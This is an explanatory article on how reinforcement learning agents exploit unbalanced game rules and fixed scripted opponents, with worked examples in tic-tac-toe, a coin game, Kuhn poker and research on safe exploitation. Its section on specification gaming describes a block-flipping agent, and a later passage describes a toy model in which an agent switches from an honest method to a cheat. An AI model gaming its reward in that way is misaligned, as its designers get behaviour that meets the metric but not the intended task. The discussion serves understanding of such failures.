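# How learned agents exploit unfair game rules and fixed opponents

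## What makes a game unfair, and what does a fixed opponent change?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Games have long been used to test the method because they have clear rules and a clear score. But a game may favour whoever moves first or contain a weapon far stronger than its designer intended, and the training opponent may be a simple script that makes the same mistake every time. An agent trained only to win will often base its whole strategy on such flaws.

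Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show this in full. The squares are numbered 1 to 9 in reading order, and the opponent is a script that always takes the lowest-numbered free square. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. It keeps a table of its estimated chance of winning from each position, with every undecided position starting at one half. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random. As it plays, it shifts the estimate for each position slightly toward the estimate for the position that followed, so over many games, wins raise the estimates for the positions that led to them, all the way back to the opening.

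The method produces a policy, a rule for choosing a move in each situation. One policy that beats this script is to fill the bottom row. The agent takes 7 and the script takes 1, the agent takes 8 and the script takes 2, and then the agent takes 9 and wins. Since no policy can earn more than a win in every game, nothing in the method pushes the agent toward sounder play.

The same plan fails if the script moves first, because the script then holds 1, 2 and 3 before the agent gets to 9. A player's role, such as first or second mover, is called its seat, and a policy that is perfect in one seat can be hopeless in the other. Playing centre, top right and bottom left, in that order, beats this script from both seats. The script is a fixed opponent, meaning one whose policy does not change while the agent trains. A learned program with its learning switched off is also a fixed opponent. A person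 is not, because they would start blocking the bottom row after losing to it once or twice.

### Four things that go by the name of unfairness

People who call a game unfair often mean that its sides are unequal. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) describes chess as well balanced, with perhaps a slight advantage for the first player. It puts wargames near the other extreme because the two sides commonly differ in capabilities, units, starting positions and objectives. In the Ms Pac-Man versus ghosts competition, one program could control Pac-Man and another the entire team of ghosts, so the two players had different moves available.

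*Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives a plain example of an unfair game. Player one commanded two infantry units. Player two had one, sheltered by a line of mountains, and could hope for a draw if player one made a mistake. The neural network seemed to learn player one's strategy more easily, possibly because player two rarely reached a position from which it could push for a win, which left few examples of winning to learn from. If so, giving one side an advantage distorts the training as well as the score.

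Different pieces or goals can be a sign that one player has an advantage, but they don't prove it. Xu, Kadam and Lieberherr (2021), in *First-Order Problem Solving through Neural MCTS based Reinforcement Learning*, define a game as symmetric when relabelling the positions and moves can turn one player's situation into the other's. In chess, turning the board round and swapping the colours does this. No relabelling works in Fox and Geese, where one player has a lone fox and the other a flock. Xu and colleagues add that such asymmetry makes a game easier for one player and harder for the other. That seems right as a tendency, but two quite different armies can be evenly matched, and White may have an edge in chess from moving first, even though the game is symmetric by their definition.

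A game can give every player the same starting position but include some options that are much stronger than others. Suppose every player in a strategy game can buy archers, and archers beat anything else that costs the same. Buying cavalry is then a waste of money, and most of the designer's work goes unused. An article in the magazine Strange Horizons includes this in its notion of balance, which covers both a player's circumstances and their chosen means of playing.

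Players' interfaces can also be unequal. A program that receives every unit's position as a list of numbers and issues orders within milliseconds has an advantage, not written in the rules, over a person using a screen and a mouse.

Finally, the opponent may be unable to adapt. The tic-tac-toe script plays on an even board but would lose every game to the same three moves. Swapping seats after each game would even out a first-move advantage, but not the advantages that come from the archers, the millisecond orders or the script.

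### What a seat is worth

Game theory makes the idea of an unequal seat exact for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A 2013 tutorial, MIT OpenCourseWare's *2-person 0-sum Games*, has a useful example because the game looks even. Two players, here Odd and Even, each show a coin at the same moment. If the coins differ, Odd wins $3 from Even. If both show heads, Even wins $2, and if both show tails, Even wins $4. In dollars won by Odd:

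| | Even shows heads | Even shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Odd shows heads** | −2 | +3 |
| **Odd shows tails** | +3 | −4 |

The four entries add up to zero, and if both players toss their coins, neither gains in the long run. But Odd can do better by showing heads at random 7 times in 12. When Even shows heads, Odd averages (7/12)(−2) + (5/12)(3) = 1/12. When Even shows tails, Odd averages (7/12)(3) + (5/12)(−4) = 1/12. So Odd wins about 8 cents a round on average, whatever Even does. Even can hold Odd to that amount by also showing heads at random 7 times in 12.

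The two guarantees meet at the game value, which is the average payoff a seat earns when both sides play optimally. This value is +1/12 for Odd's seat and −1/12 for Even's, so MIT OpenCourseWare calls the game unfair. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet when each player has finitely many options, so every such game has a value.

By this standard, exactly fair games are rare. In *The Probability that a Random Game is Unfair*, Cover (1966) derived the chance that a game with random payoffs has a positive value for a given player. When both players have the same number of options, each has a one-half chance of being favored, so the probability of an exactly fair game is zero. When the numbers differ, the player with more options is more likely to be favored. By his formula, the chance is 13 in 16 for a player with four options against two, and about 97% for a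 player with twenty against ten. Designers do not choose payoffs at random, but the result suggests that making a game fair takes work.

Some people use "fair" to mean something other than the game value. Weisstein's *Fair Game*, an entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, calls a game unfair if a given player can always win by playing correctly. The coin game is not unfair by that definition, since Odd loses many individual rounds. People who build games tend to judge fairness by results. *Level the Level* (2025), a paper on automatically adjusting game maps, counts a level as balanced when both players win equally often. Its initial levels favoured one player or the other in almost equal proportions (50.1%) when the players were of the same type, but strongly favoured one particular player when the types differed.

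Win rates are easy to collect, but they depend on who is playing. Tic-tac-toe is a draw under optimal play, so neither seat has an advantage. But when both players move at random, the first wins about twice as often as the second. The game value depends only on the rules, so it is a better measure of fairness whenever it can be computed.

### Dominant strategies, best responses and exploitability

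A dominant strategy, in the strict sense, is at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does. Neither coin player has one, because Odd wins when the coins differ and Even wins when they match. A misprint in the rules could create one. If the −4 became +4, tails would pay Odd $3 against heads and $4 against tails, while heads would pay −$2 and $3. Odd should then show tails every time, and the best Even could do is show heads and lose $3 a round.

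Game designers also use the term loosely, for an option that is far too strong, like the archers. Strict dominance holds against every possible opponent, but an option that has won every match so far may have a counter that nobody has tried. If so, some of its apparent strength comes from the opponents it has faced.

A best response is the policy that earns the most against one given opponent. Suppose Even is a script that tosses a fair coin. Odd's best response is to always show heads, which earns an average of 50 cents a round, six times the game value. A policy's exploitability is how much a best response earns against it beyond the game value, so this script's exploitability is 5/12 of a dollar, or about 42 cents. A script that always showed heads would lose $3 a round to a best response and have an exploitability of about $2.92. A script that shows heads 7 times in 12 has an exploitability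 of zero, but Odd still earns the game value against it. A payoff can therefore, in principle, be split into a part from the rules and a part from the opponent's errors.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall of player *i*'s policy π as

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)),

where v* is the value of player *i*'s seat, b(π) is the opponent's best response, and v(π, b(π)) is what player *i* earns when the two meet. They then average the shortfall over both seats. Since one seat's value is the negative of the other's, the values cancel, which is convenient because finding the game value is in general as hard as finding optimal play. If both coin players toss fair coins, a best responder in either seat earns 50 cents. The average is 50 cents, and nobody needed to know that the game favours Odd.

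Exploitability is a worst-case measure, and it can mislead. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. The first is the better player, but both have the maximum exploitability because a best responder beats either of them. They suggest also considering how much training it takes to learn the winning line. In large games, exploitability is impractical to compute exactly. An exact best response in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em would require going through around 10^160 decision points, so they train an agent to find an approximate best response.

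### Why an opponent's habits look like rules

They can use ordinary reinforcement learning for this because once one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes a single-player problem. To an agent, an environment amounts to a set of probabilities: given the situation *s* and the agent's action *a*, how likely is each next situation *s′*? In a two-player game the answer also depends on the opponent's reply *b*. But if the opponent chooses each reply with a fixed probability π(b | s, a), one can average over the replies:

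T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s, a) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

Here T stands for the rules and π for the opponent's habits. The agent only sees samples from T′, which combines the two. In the tic-tac-toe example, "three in a row wins" and "square 1 fills up after the opening move" are equally reliable patterns for the agent to use, and the reward doesn't indicate that only the first is part of the game and the second is an accident of the training set-up.

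If the opponent is also learning, π changes during training, and T′ changes with it. Researchers call this non-stationarity and mostly treat it as a nuisance, because the agent has to keep adapting and may never settle. One benefit is that a policy that relies on a particular mistake stops working once the opponent corrects it.

The textbook section *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* points out that an opponent could play badly on purpose until the learner settles on a poor strategy, then switch to a strategy that exploits it. This is easy to do in the coin game, where a long run of rounds against the fair-coin script teaches Odd to show heads every time. An Even player who then also shows heads every time wins $2 a round from Odd, even though the rules favor Odd. As the textbook notes, Odd could recover by learning from the new opponent, but only if its learning is still switched on.

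Games with unequal sides probably have fixed opponents more often than other games do. The usual way to avoid a fixed opponent is self-play, in which the agent trains against current or past copies of itself. *AI and Wargaming* points out that this is hard in a very asymmetric game, because a policy for the Blue side is a poor model of what Red will do. Xu and colleagues note that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, could learn one policy for both colours by flipping the board, whereas an asymmetric game needs a separate policy for each role. A developer with an asymmetric game and a small budget therefore has some reason to write a script for the other side instead of training an agent to play it.

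### The puzzle

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

The tic-tac-toe agent may not belong in the same category. It made only legal moves, and it was rewarded for winning, which was the stated aim of the game. But its designers presumably wanted a program that could play tic-tac-toe, and they got one that fills the bottom row. It earned the maximum reward and may have learned nothing they wanted. Researchers disagree about whether to call this a flaw in the specification or good play.

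## How much of a win comes from the rules and how much from the opponent?

An agent may beat a fixed opponent because it has a favourable seat, because the opponent makes mistakes, or both. In a two-player zero-sum game, anyone who can calculate the game value can work out exactly how much each contributed to the agent's winnings.

### Why the search for reward is a search for a best response

Researchers model a game that unfolds over many moves as a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of moves for each player in each state, the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a, b) introduced earlier, and a reward R(s, a, b). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and moves, not on how the players got there. A Markov decision process is a Markov game with one player, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to solve it.

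Fixing the opponent's policy, σ, turns the game into a decision process. Averaging over the opponent's replies removes *b* from the transition probabilities, as it did for the tic-tac-toe script, and the rewards average in the same way:

R′(s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · R(s, a, b).

If the agent follows policy π, every sequence of states and agent moves is exactly as likely in the decision process as in the game against the fixed opponent σ, so π has the same average payoff, u(π, σ), in both. The best policy in the decision process is therefore the one with the highest u(π, σ), which is the definition of a best response to σ. The designer may have wanted a good all-round player, but they trained the agent to find a best response to one opponent.

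This assumes that the opponent's choices depend only on the state. If a script retaliates after two attacks, the state has to include a count of attacks. Hidden cards complicate this further, because the agent must choose without knowing the full state. Even so, *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that responding to known policies is still a single-agent optimisation, and that the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the game, however many opponents there are.

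Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that there is always a deterministic best response. In the coin game, Odd had to randomise to secure the game value, but it could maximise its payoff against the fair-coin script without randomising. Training against a fixed opponent therefore gives an agent no reason to become unpredictable.

### Splitting the payoff

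Let v be the game value of the agent's seat, and let m(σ) be what a best response earns against σ. Then

u(π, σ) = v + [m(σ) − v] − [m(σ) − u(π, σ)].

The equation always holds because it only adds and subtracts the same quantities. The term v is the advantage from the rules. The first bracket is the gain available from the opponent's errors, also called the opponent's exploitability. It cannot be negative, because an optimal policy guarantees v and a best response earns at least as much. It is zero when the opponent plays optimally. The second bracket is the agent's shortfall from a best response, which also cannot be negative.

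### A worked example in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn analysed in 1950, is small enough to work out by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player either bets one more chip or passes. After a bet, the second player calls by matching it, or folds and gives up the pot. After a pass, the second player may pass too, or bet, in which case the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts six situations for each player. With two choices in each, a player has only 64 deterministic policies, so a computer can check any claim about the game by trying them all.

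The game favours the second player. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, give that player's only optimal policy. With the king, always bet or call. With the queen, pass after a pass, and call a bet one time in three. With the jack, fold to a bet, and bluff after a pass one time in three. Against this policy, the first player's options earn the following average number of chips:

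| First player's card | Bet | Pass, then fold to a bet | Pass, then call a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 | −3/2 |
| Queen | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| King | 7/6 | 2/3 | 7/6 |

Choosing the best option in every row gives (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = −1/18. The first player can also hold the loss to 1/18, for example by always passing and, if the second player bets, folding the jack, calling with the king, and calling with the queen one time in three. The second player can then average at most −1 with the jack, 0 with the queen and 7/6 with the king, or 1/18 a hand overall. So the game value is −1/18 for the first player and 1/18 for the second.

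Now let the fixed opponent be a timid script that bets and calls only with the king. If the agent sits in the first seat, its options earn:

| Agent's card | Bet | Pass, then fold to a bet | Pass, then call a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/2 | −1 | −3/2 |
| Queen | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| King | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent's best response to the script is to bet with the jack and pass with the queen. When the agent bets with the jack, half the time the script holds the queen and folds, so the agent wins 1. The other half, the script holds the king and calls, so the agent loses 2. The average is −1/2, which is better than the certain loss of 1 from passing and folding. When the agent passes with the queen, it wins 1 from the jack in a showdown and loses 1 to the king by folding, for an average of 0. With the king, the agent wins 1 whatever it does, because the script never puts in a second chip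 unless it holds the king itself. Averaged over the three cards, the agent wins (−1/2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/6 of a chip per hand.

In the second seat, the agent knows more before it acts. If the script bets, it must hold the king, so the agent folds and loses 1. This happens in a third of hands. If the script passes, it holds a jack or a queen and will fold to any bet, so the agent bets and wins 1. The agent wins an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 per hand.

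| Agent's seat | Payoff of a best response | Advantage from the rules | Gain from the opponent's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3/18 | −1/18 | 4/18 |
| Second | 6/18 | 1/18 | 5/18 |
| Average of the two | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

As in the coin game, averaging over the seats cancels the rules' share, which is why evaluators often make players swap seats. The difference between the seats, however, depends on both the rules and the opponent. The agent earns 3/18 more in the second seat than in the first. The rules account for 2/18 of that, and the other 1/18 arises because the script's timid play loses more when the script moves first. Someone who judged the game's fairness from this agent's results would overstate the second seat's advantage by 50%.

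An optimal player would gain nothing from the script's timid play. Every optimal policy earns −1/18 against it in the first seat, and the optimal policy earns 1/18 in the second. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) states the general result that a player who follows an optimal policy in both seats cannot lose on average, but may fail to profit even from a highly exploitable opponent. When the player makes no profit, the split shows a shortfall from a best response as large as the opponent's errors.

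### When an overpowered option is open to both sides

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider et al., 2025) defines a symmetric game as one in which swapping the players' policies swaps their payoffs. Such a game always has a value of zero. If one player could guarantee a positive average payoff, the other could guarantee the same amount by using the same policy, but they can't both come out ahead when one player's gain is the other's loss.

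This condition is stricter than the relabelling of positions described earlier. A single game of chess does not meet it, because only one player moves first. Assigning seats at random makes any two-player zero-sum game symmetric in this stricter sense, which also shows why averaging over seats removes the advantage from the rules.

In the strategy game where both players can buy the overpowered archers, an agent that always buys them wins every battle against a script that always buys cavalry. The seats are identical, so the game value is zero and, under the split, the whole win comes from the script's error in not buying archers. The same policy earns nothing against another archer army. If only one seat could buy archers, that seat would have a higher game value, and the same win would count as an advantage from the rules.

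"Error" here means only that the script could have earned more. The script may have played as the designer hoped people would, and the designer might well blame the price of archers for the loss. The split identifies who could have prevented the loss by playing differently, but it doesn't test whether the rules are well designed.

### Why a best response can be fragile

The timid script never bets without the king, so an agent in the second seat never faces a bet while holding the king. Training against the script therefore can't teach it what to do in that situation. An agent that bets after every pass and folds to every bet earns the full 1/3 per hand against the script, and it would earn the same if it called with the king.

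The difference would show against another opponent. When the agent that always folds plays second, the first player can bet with the jack or the queen and win 1 chip each time. With the king, they can pass, let the agent bet, and call to win 2. The agent loses (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3 chips a hand on average, so its exploitability is 4/3 + 1/18 = 25/18.

Better play in situations that never arise against the script would reduce the damage but not remove it. The least exploitable best response always bets and calls with the king, and passes with the queen after a pass. It still bluffs with every jack and folds the queen to every bet, because it needs to do both to win the full amount from the script. A first player who knows this strategy can win 1/3 of a chip per hand from it, the same amount the strategy wins from the script.

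In larger games, an opponent's exact strategy is harder to know, and a response to a slightly wrong model can perform badly. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, studied this in two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bets have a fixed size. They recorded how each of seven poker programs played, usually over 5 million hands, built a simplified model of it, and calculated a best response to the model. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand; a player who always folds loses 750. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it, but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the seven other programs they tested it against. A near-optimal program won only 93 from A60 but did not lose to any of the programs.

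A person or program facing a new opponent has far fewer hands to learn from. Hoehn and colleagues had a program estimate a fixed opponent's habits in Kuhn poker, where only two numbers describing those habits were unknown. The program needed about 200 hands to come close to the maximum winnings against one opponent, and several hundred against most others. Even a rough model was useful, since switching from exploration to exploitation after only 50 hands worked well for matches of 50 to 400 hands.

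### Restricted Nash response

A compromise is to limit how much the agent can lose if its model of the opponent is wrong. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) introduced ε-safe policies, whose exploitability is at most a chosen amount ε. An agent can then look for the ε-safe policy that earns the most against its model. That policy is hard to compute directly, and according to Johanson and colleagues, nobody had done so in any game larger than rock-paper-scissors.

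Their alternative, the restricted Nash response, finds a Nash equilibrium of a modified game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are each a best response to the other, and in a two-player zero-sum game these policies are optimal. Before each hand of the modified game, chance decides whether the opponent must follow the model, which happens with probability p, or can play however it likes. The agent does not see which. It plays optimally for the original game when p = 0 and plays a best response to the model when p = 1. For values in between, it has to exploit the expected habits while guarding against an opponent who knows its policy.

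Johanson and colleagues proved that the result is the best possible trade for the risk taken. If a restricted Nash response π has exploitability ε, no other ε-safe policy earns more against the model. To see why, let σ be the model and let τ be what the opponent does when free. In equilibrium τ does as much damage to π as possible, so π earns

p · u(π, σ) + (1 − p)(v − ε).

Any other ε-safe policy π′ earns at least v − ε against τ, so it earns at least

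p · u(π′, σ) + (1 − p)(v − ε).

But π is a best response to this mixture of σ and τ, so π′ cannot earn more than π in total. Subtracting the common term gives u(π′, σ) ≤ u(π, σ).

Kuhn poker provides an example of this compromise. Suppose the agent is in the second seat and its model of the opponent is the timid script. Starting from the optimal policy, it can win more from the script by bluffing more often with the jack or by folding the queen more often. Its exploitability rises by one chip for each extra chip it earns by bluffing, and by three for each extra chip it saves by folding the queen. The restricted Nash response is therefore the optimal policy until p reaches 1/2. Above 1/2 it bluffs with every jack, and above 3/4 it also folds every queen.

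| Agent's policy in the second seat | Average against the timid script | Average against its worst opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1/18 | 1/18 | 0 |
| Bluffs with every jack, calls with one queen in three | 5/18 | −3/18 | 4/18 |
| Least exploitable best response | 6/18 | −6/18 | 7/18 |
| Best response that folds to every bet | 6/18 | −24/18 | 25/18 |

The policy in the second row captures four-fifths of the available gain. Gaining the remaining 1/18 of a chip would nearly double its exploitability. As long as p is below 1, the method also rules out the policy in the last row, because that policy folds the king, which the free opponent would exploit.

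The trade-off was similarly favourable in Texas hold'em. Johanson and colleagues chose p for each opponent so that exploitability within the simplified game was about 100. The restricted response to A60 won 582 from it, roughly a quarter of what the best response won, but its worst result against any other program was a loss of 45. It won an average of 78 across all eight opponents, compared with 56 for the near-optimal program and a loss of 142 for the best response.

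### Safe exploitation

A restricted Nash response still risks earning less than the game value. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) tried to avoid that risk over a repeated game. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini, but then disproved their own conjecture.

In this method, the agent risks only what the opponent has already given away. The opponent gives a gift when its play is not a best response to some optimal policy, so that playing that policy would earn the agent more than the game value. The agent keeps a running total of these gifts, starting at zero. In one version, the agent calculates a best response to its model of the opponent before each hand and checks how exploitable that response is. If the total is at least as large as the exploitability, the agent plays the best response. Otherwise it plays an optimal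 policy. After the hand, it updates the total, assuming that the opponent would have done as much damage as possible wherever its behaviour was not visible. Over the match, the agent's expected winnings are at least the game value per hand, whatever the opponent does.

Only some mistakes give an optimal opponent extra winnings. If a first player calls a bet with the jack, for example, the optimal second player wins an extra chip whenever it holds the king, or one deal in six. The timid script never makes this kind of mistake. Every optimal policy earns exactly the game value against it, so the running total stays at zero. An agent that insists on this guarantee therefore never gets to exploit the script, even though the script's exploitability in the first seat is 5/18.

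The method also needs an exact optimal policy, which nobody has for a game as large as no-limit Texas hold'em. Jeary and Turrini adapt it by replacing the game value with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting policy. The agent can then exploit opponents without falling below that worst-case payoff, which may be well below the game value.

Allowing a tiny expected loss makes much more exploitation possible. Müller and colleagues point out that Ganzfried and Sandholm give no guarantee of how much the agent will win from a weak opponent, and they offer an algorithm for symmetric games that provides one. It starts by following an optimal policy almost entirely, with a small weight on a second policy that learns from results. Whenever it estimates that the optimal policy is doing much worse than some alternative, it doubles the weight on the second policy. If the agent can lose at most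 1 unit per round, its expected loss over the whole match is also at most 1 unit, however long the match lasts. Against a fixed opponent with a weakness the algorithm can use, the agent's winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

It can miss some weaknesses because it only tries moves that the optimal policy sometimes makes. That restriction would not matter against the timid script from the second seat, because the optimal policy there already bluffs with some jacks and folds some queens.

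*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) adds a check to the restricted response before every change of policy. The agent counts how often the opponent takes each kind of action and treats a habit as real only when the evidence clearly distinguishes it from optimal play. It then computes restricted responses to those habits at several values of p. Before using one, it calculates the policy's exact exploitability and rejects the policy if that exceeds a fixed limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but the expected loss cannot exceed the limit.

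The agent played Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Against 24 scripted opponents, it ended up winning 0.209 chips a hand more than the game value, while a perfectly informed best response would have won 1.169 more. Playing a best response to the same model half the time and an optimal policy the other half won slightly more, 0.227, but at one point had an exploitability of 2.04.

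Li and Huang also tested their agent against the trap described earlier, in which an opponent plays badly on purpose and then starts exploiting the agent. It lost 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for the same agent without a budget. But its caution made it slow to find weaknesses. When an opponent strayed only slightly from optimal play across many situations, confirming a single habit could take about a thousand observations. The agent found something to exploit in only one of twelve such opponents when matches lasted 800 hands, and in seven of them when matches lasted 5,000.

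## How does a learning agent find an advantage that nobody pointed out?

Li and Huang's poker agent looked for its opponent's habits by counting actions and testing the counts. Most trained agents instead adjust their policy after each batch of games, and a weak rule or a careless opponent affects them only by making some moves earn slightly more reward than others.

### The discovery loop

Suppose an agent plays a strategy game against a script that defends badly against early attacks. At first the agent's moves are close to random, so it attacks early in some games and builds up its economy in others. It wins a little more often when it attacks early. After a win, the training algorithm raises the probability of the moves that came before it. The algorithm doesn't identify which moves mattered, so useless moves from the same game also become more likely. But useless moves turn up about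 equally often in wins and losses, so over many games the changes to their probability mostly average out, while the early attack keeps becoming more likely.

The agent now attacks early more often, so it gets more practice at following up, which can raise the attack's win rate further. Meanwhile, it uses the economic opening less and less, until it hardly tries it at all. The agent doesn't need a concept of "the script's weakness" for this to happen. It doesn't strictly need gradients either. In 1981, Eurisko altered its designs and kept the ones that won.

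### A calculation with two openings

Let the agent choose between openings A and B, which win 60% and 50% of games against a fixed opponent. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected rewards differ by Δ = 0.10. The agent keeps a score for each opening, θ_A and θ_B, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into the probability p of playing A:

p = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = θ_A − θ_B.

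The average reward is 0.5 + Δp. Policy gradient methods, a standard family of learning methods, move each score in the direction that raises the average reward. The step is the learning rate η times the slope of the average reward with respect to that score. This slope is Δp(1 − p) for θ_A and −Δp(1 − p) for θ_B, so each update increases z by 2ηΔp(1 − p).

Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, treats such updates as a continuous flow, which makes them easy to add up. Since 1/(p(1 − p)) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z), the flow satisfies

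(2 + e^z + e^(−z)) dz = 2ηΔ dt.

The agent starts at p = 0.5, where z = 0. At p = 0.95, e^z is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Integrating between these points gives the number of updates T:

2 ln 19 + 19 − 1/19 = 2ηΔT, so T ≈ 12.42/(ηΔ).

The agent needs a number of updates equal to about 124 divided by the learning rate for a gap of 0.10, and 621 divided by the learning rate for a gap of 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 1,240 updates for the larger gap and 6,200 for the smaller one, five times as many.

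The factor p(1 − p) makes learning fastest when the agent uses both openings equally and very slow when it almost always plays the same one. Going from 50% to 80% takes 33/η updates, but going on to 95% takes another 92/η. An agent that starts out playing the better opening in 1% of games needs 541/η updates to reach 50%. If the opponent changes and B becomes better by 0.10, an agent that plays A 95% of the time needs 124/η updates to return to an even split.

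Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". With any number of options, the exact update to an option's score is proportional to its probability times its advantage, which is how much better it does than the agent's current average. If two options are equally good and a third is worse, the good option that starts out more likely pulls steadily further ahead of the other.

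Geodesic also tested unequal rewards, with an honest method that succeeded 80% of the time and a cheat that always succeeded. When the cheat was rare enough at the start, the agent learned the honest method first. With more training it switched to the cheat, because in this model exact gradients always reach the best option eventually.

### What sampling noise adds

The calculation above assumes that the agent knows each opening's true win rate, but in practice it updates after each game based on the result. When the agent plays each opening half the time, the basic update rule raises z by η after a win with A, lowers it by η after a win with B, and leaves it unchanged after a loss. Wins with A make up 30% of games and wins with B 25%, so z rises by an average of 0.05η per game, with a standard deviation of 0.74η. The average total rise takes about 220 games to equal the standard deviation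 of the total change. If the openings win 52% and 50% of the time, it takes about 5,100 games.

A smaller learning rate averages over more games, which makes the agent less likely to settle on the wrong opening. Lattimore finds that with two options, a rate just below the gap between them is close to ideal, and he cites an earlier proof that learning can fail when the rate is above the gap. An agent following this rule needs at least 1,240 updates for a gap of 0.10 and at least 31,000 for a gap of 0.02, so the minimum is 25 times higher when the gap is one-fifth the size.

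More options can make this much worse. Lattimore constructs a case with two good options, one slightly better than the other, and many very poor ones. While the agent is learning to avoid the poor options, chance puts one of the good ones ahead, and by the time the agent has all but stopped choosing the poor ones, that option has nearly all the probability. If it is the slightly worse of the two, the agent has to recover from a very bad starting point. Avoiding this can require a learning rate as small as the square of the gap between the two good options, or 0.0004 for a gap of 0.02. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves that a rate of about that size, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough for the ordinary version of the algorithm, which updates after every game.

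*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, with unlimited training, the sampled algorithm converges to the best option at any constant learning rate. In Lattimore's example, however, the algorithm can stay on the inferior option for a very long time. Two training runs that differ only in their random numbers may therefore exploit different flaws in the same game, or one may exploit a flaw that the other misses.

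### What unequal seats do to learning

An agent playing from a weak seat has few wins to learn from. If a method also compared both seats' results with one shared average, the credit a move received would depend partly on the seat it was played from, so some methods keep a separate reward baseline for each seat.

*Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* measured the effect in a scenario with two infantry units against one behind mountains. The network trained by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Against an opponent that moved at random, it soon won 100% of its games when playing the stronger side, but never more than 35% when playing the weaker side, even with further training.

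The weak side had still learned something. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* also tested it against Goal Rush, a script that marches every unit toward the nearest victory point and attacks whatever stands in the way. The network drew 70% of those games and lost the rest, whereas a random player drew about 4%. Holding the mountains is sensible against a competent attacker with twice the force, but it is a poor way to beat an attacker that moves at random, which leaves openings that a player trained mainly to hold may not know how to use.

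In Tablut, an old board game from northern Europe, sixteen attackers try to capture a king while eight defenders help him reach a corner. Lees and Matiisen (2026), in *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, trained one network with separate outputs for the two sides. For the first 75 rounds of training, both sides won roughly 70–80% of their games against earlier versions of the network. By round 100, the attackers were winning 86% of these games and the defenders 52%. When the current network played itself, the attackers won about 65% of games.

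Lees and Matiisen could not tell whether their rules favour the attackers or whether defence is simply harder to learn. The win rates can't show which is true without the game value. The defenders' decline may also be partly due to stronger attackers joining the pool of earlier versions as training went on.

Over the same run, the network's policy entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, fell from 3.05 to 1.47. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, this is like going from choosing evenly among 21 moves to choosing evenly among about four. This narrowing is the last step of the discovery loop, but it also led the network to forget how to beat its own earlier versions, so it played worse against them. Lees and Matiisen reduced the problem by rotating the board at random, keeping old games in the training data for longer, and playing a quarter of the games against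 past versions.

*Mastering Asymmetrical Multiplayer Game with Multi-Agent Asymmetric-Evolution Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project with a more extreme imbalance. The team trained agents for the online game *Tom & Jerry*, in which four mice must push five pieces of cheese into mouse holes and then escape from a cat. Mice that move at random almost never manage this, so early in training the mouse side had almost no wins to learn from. It could instead learn from small rewards that the designers attached to steps along the way, such as picking up a piece of cheese.

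Sun and colleagues describe two ways such an imbalance reinforces itself. The losing side has to experiment to find something better, but most experiments fail while the other side keeps improving. The winning side rarely falls behind, so it forgets how to play from behind. To counter this, they gave the mice between 50% and 80% of the machines that generate training games, depending on who was winning, and altered the starting conditions. When one side had dominated for a while, the weaker side sometimes began with stronger characters, or the dominant side began with a teammate already eliminated.

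The mouse agent then won 64 of 65 games against human players, five of whom ranked in the top 1%. The humans only played as the cat, but the trained cat won more than 40% of its games against the trained mice, so an easier role does not fully explain the mice's record against people. In a separate test, mice that played 20% of their games against past opponents did better than those that played none or 50%. Sun and colleagues suggest that too many games against frozen opponents let an agent settle into a few fixed strategies that earn easy rewards.

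### Nim: a decisive advantage that self-play misses

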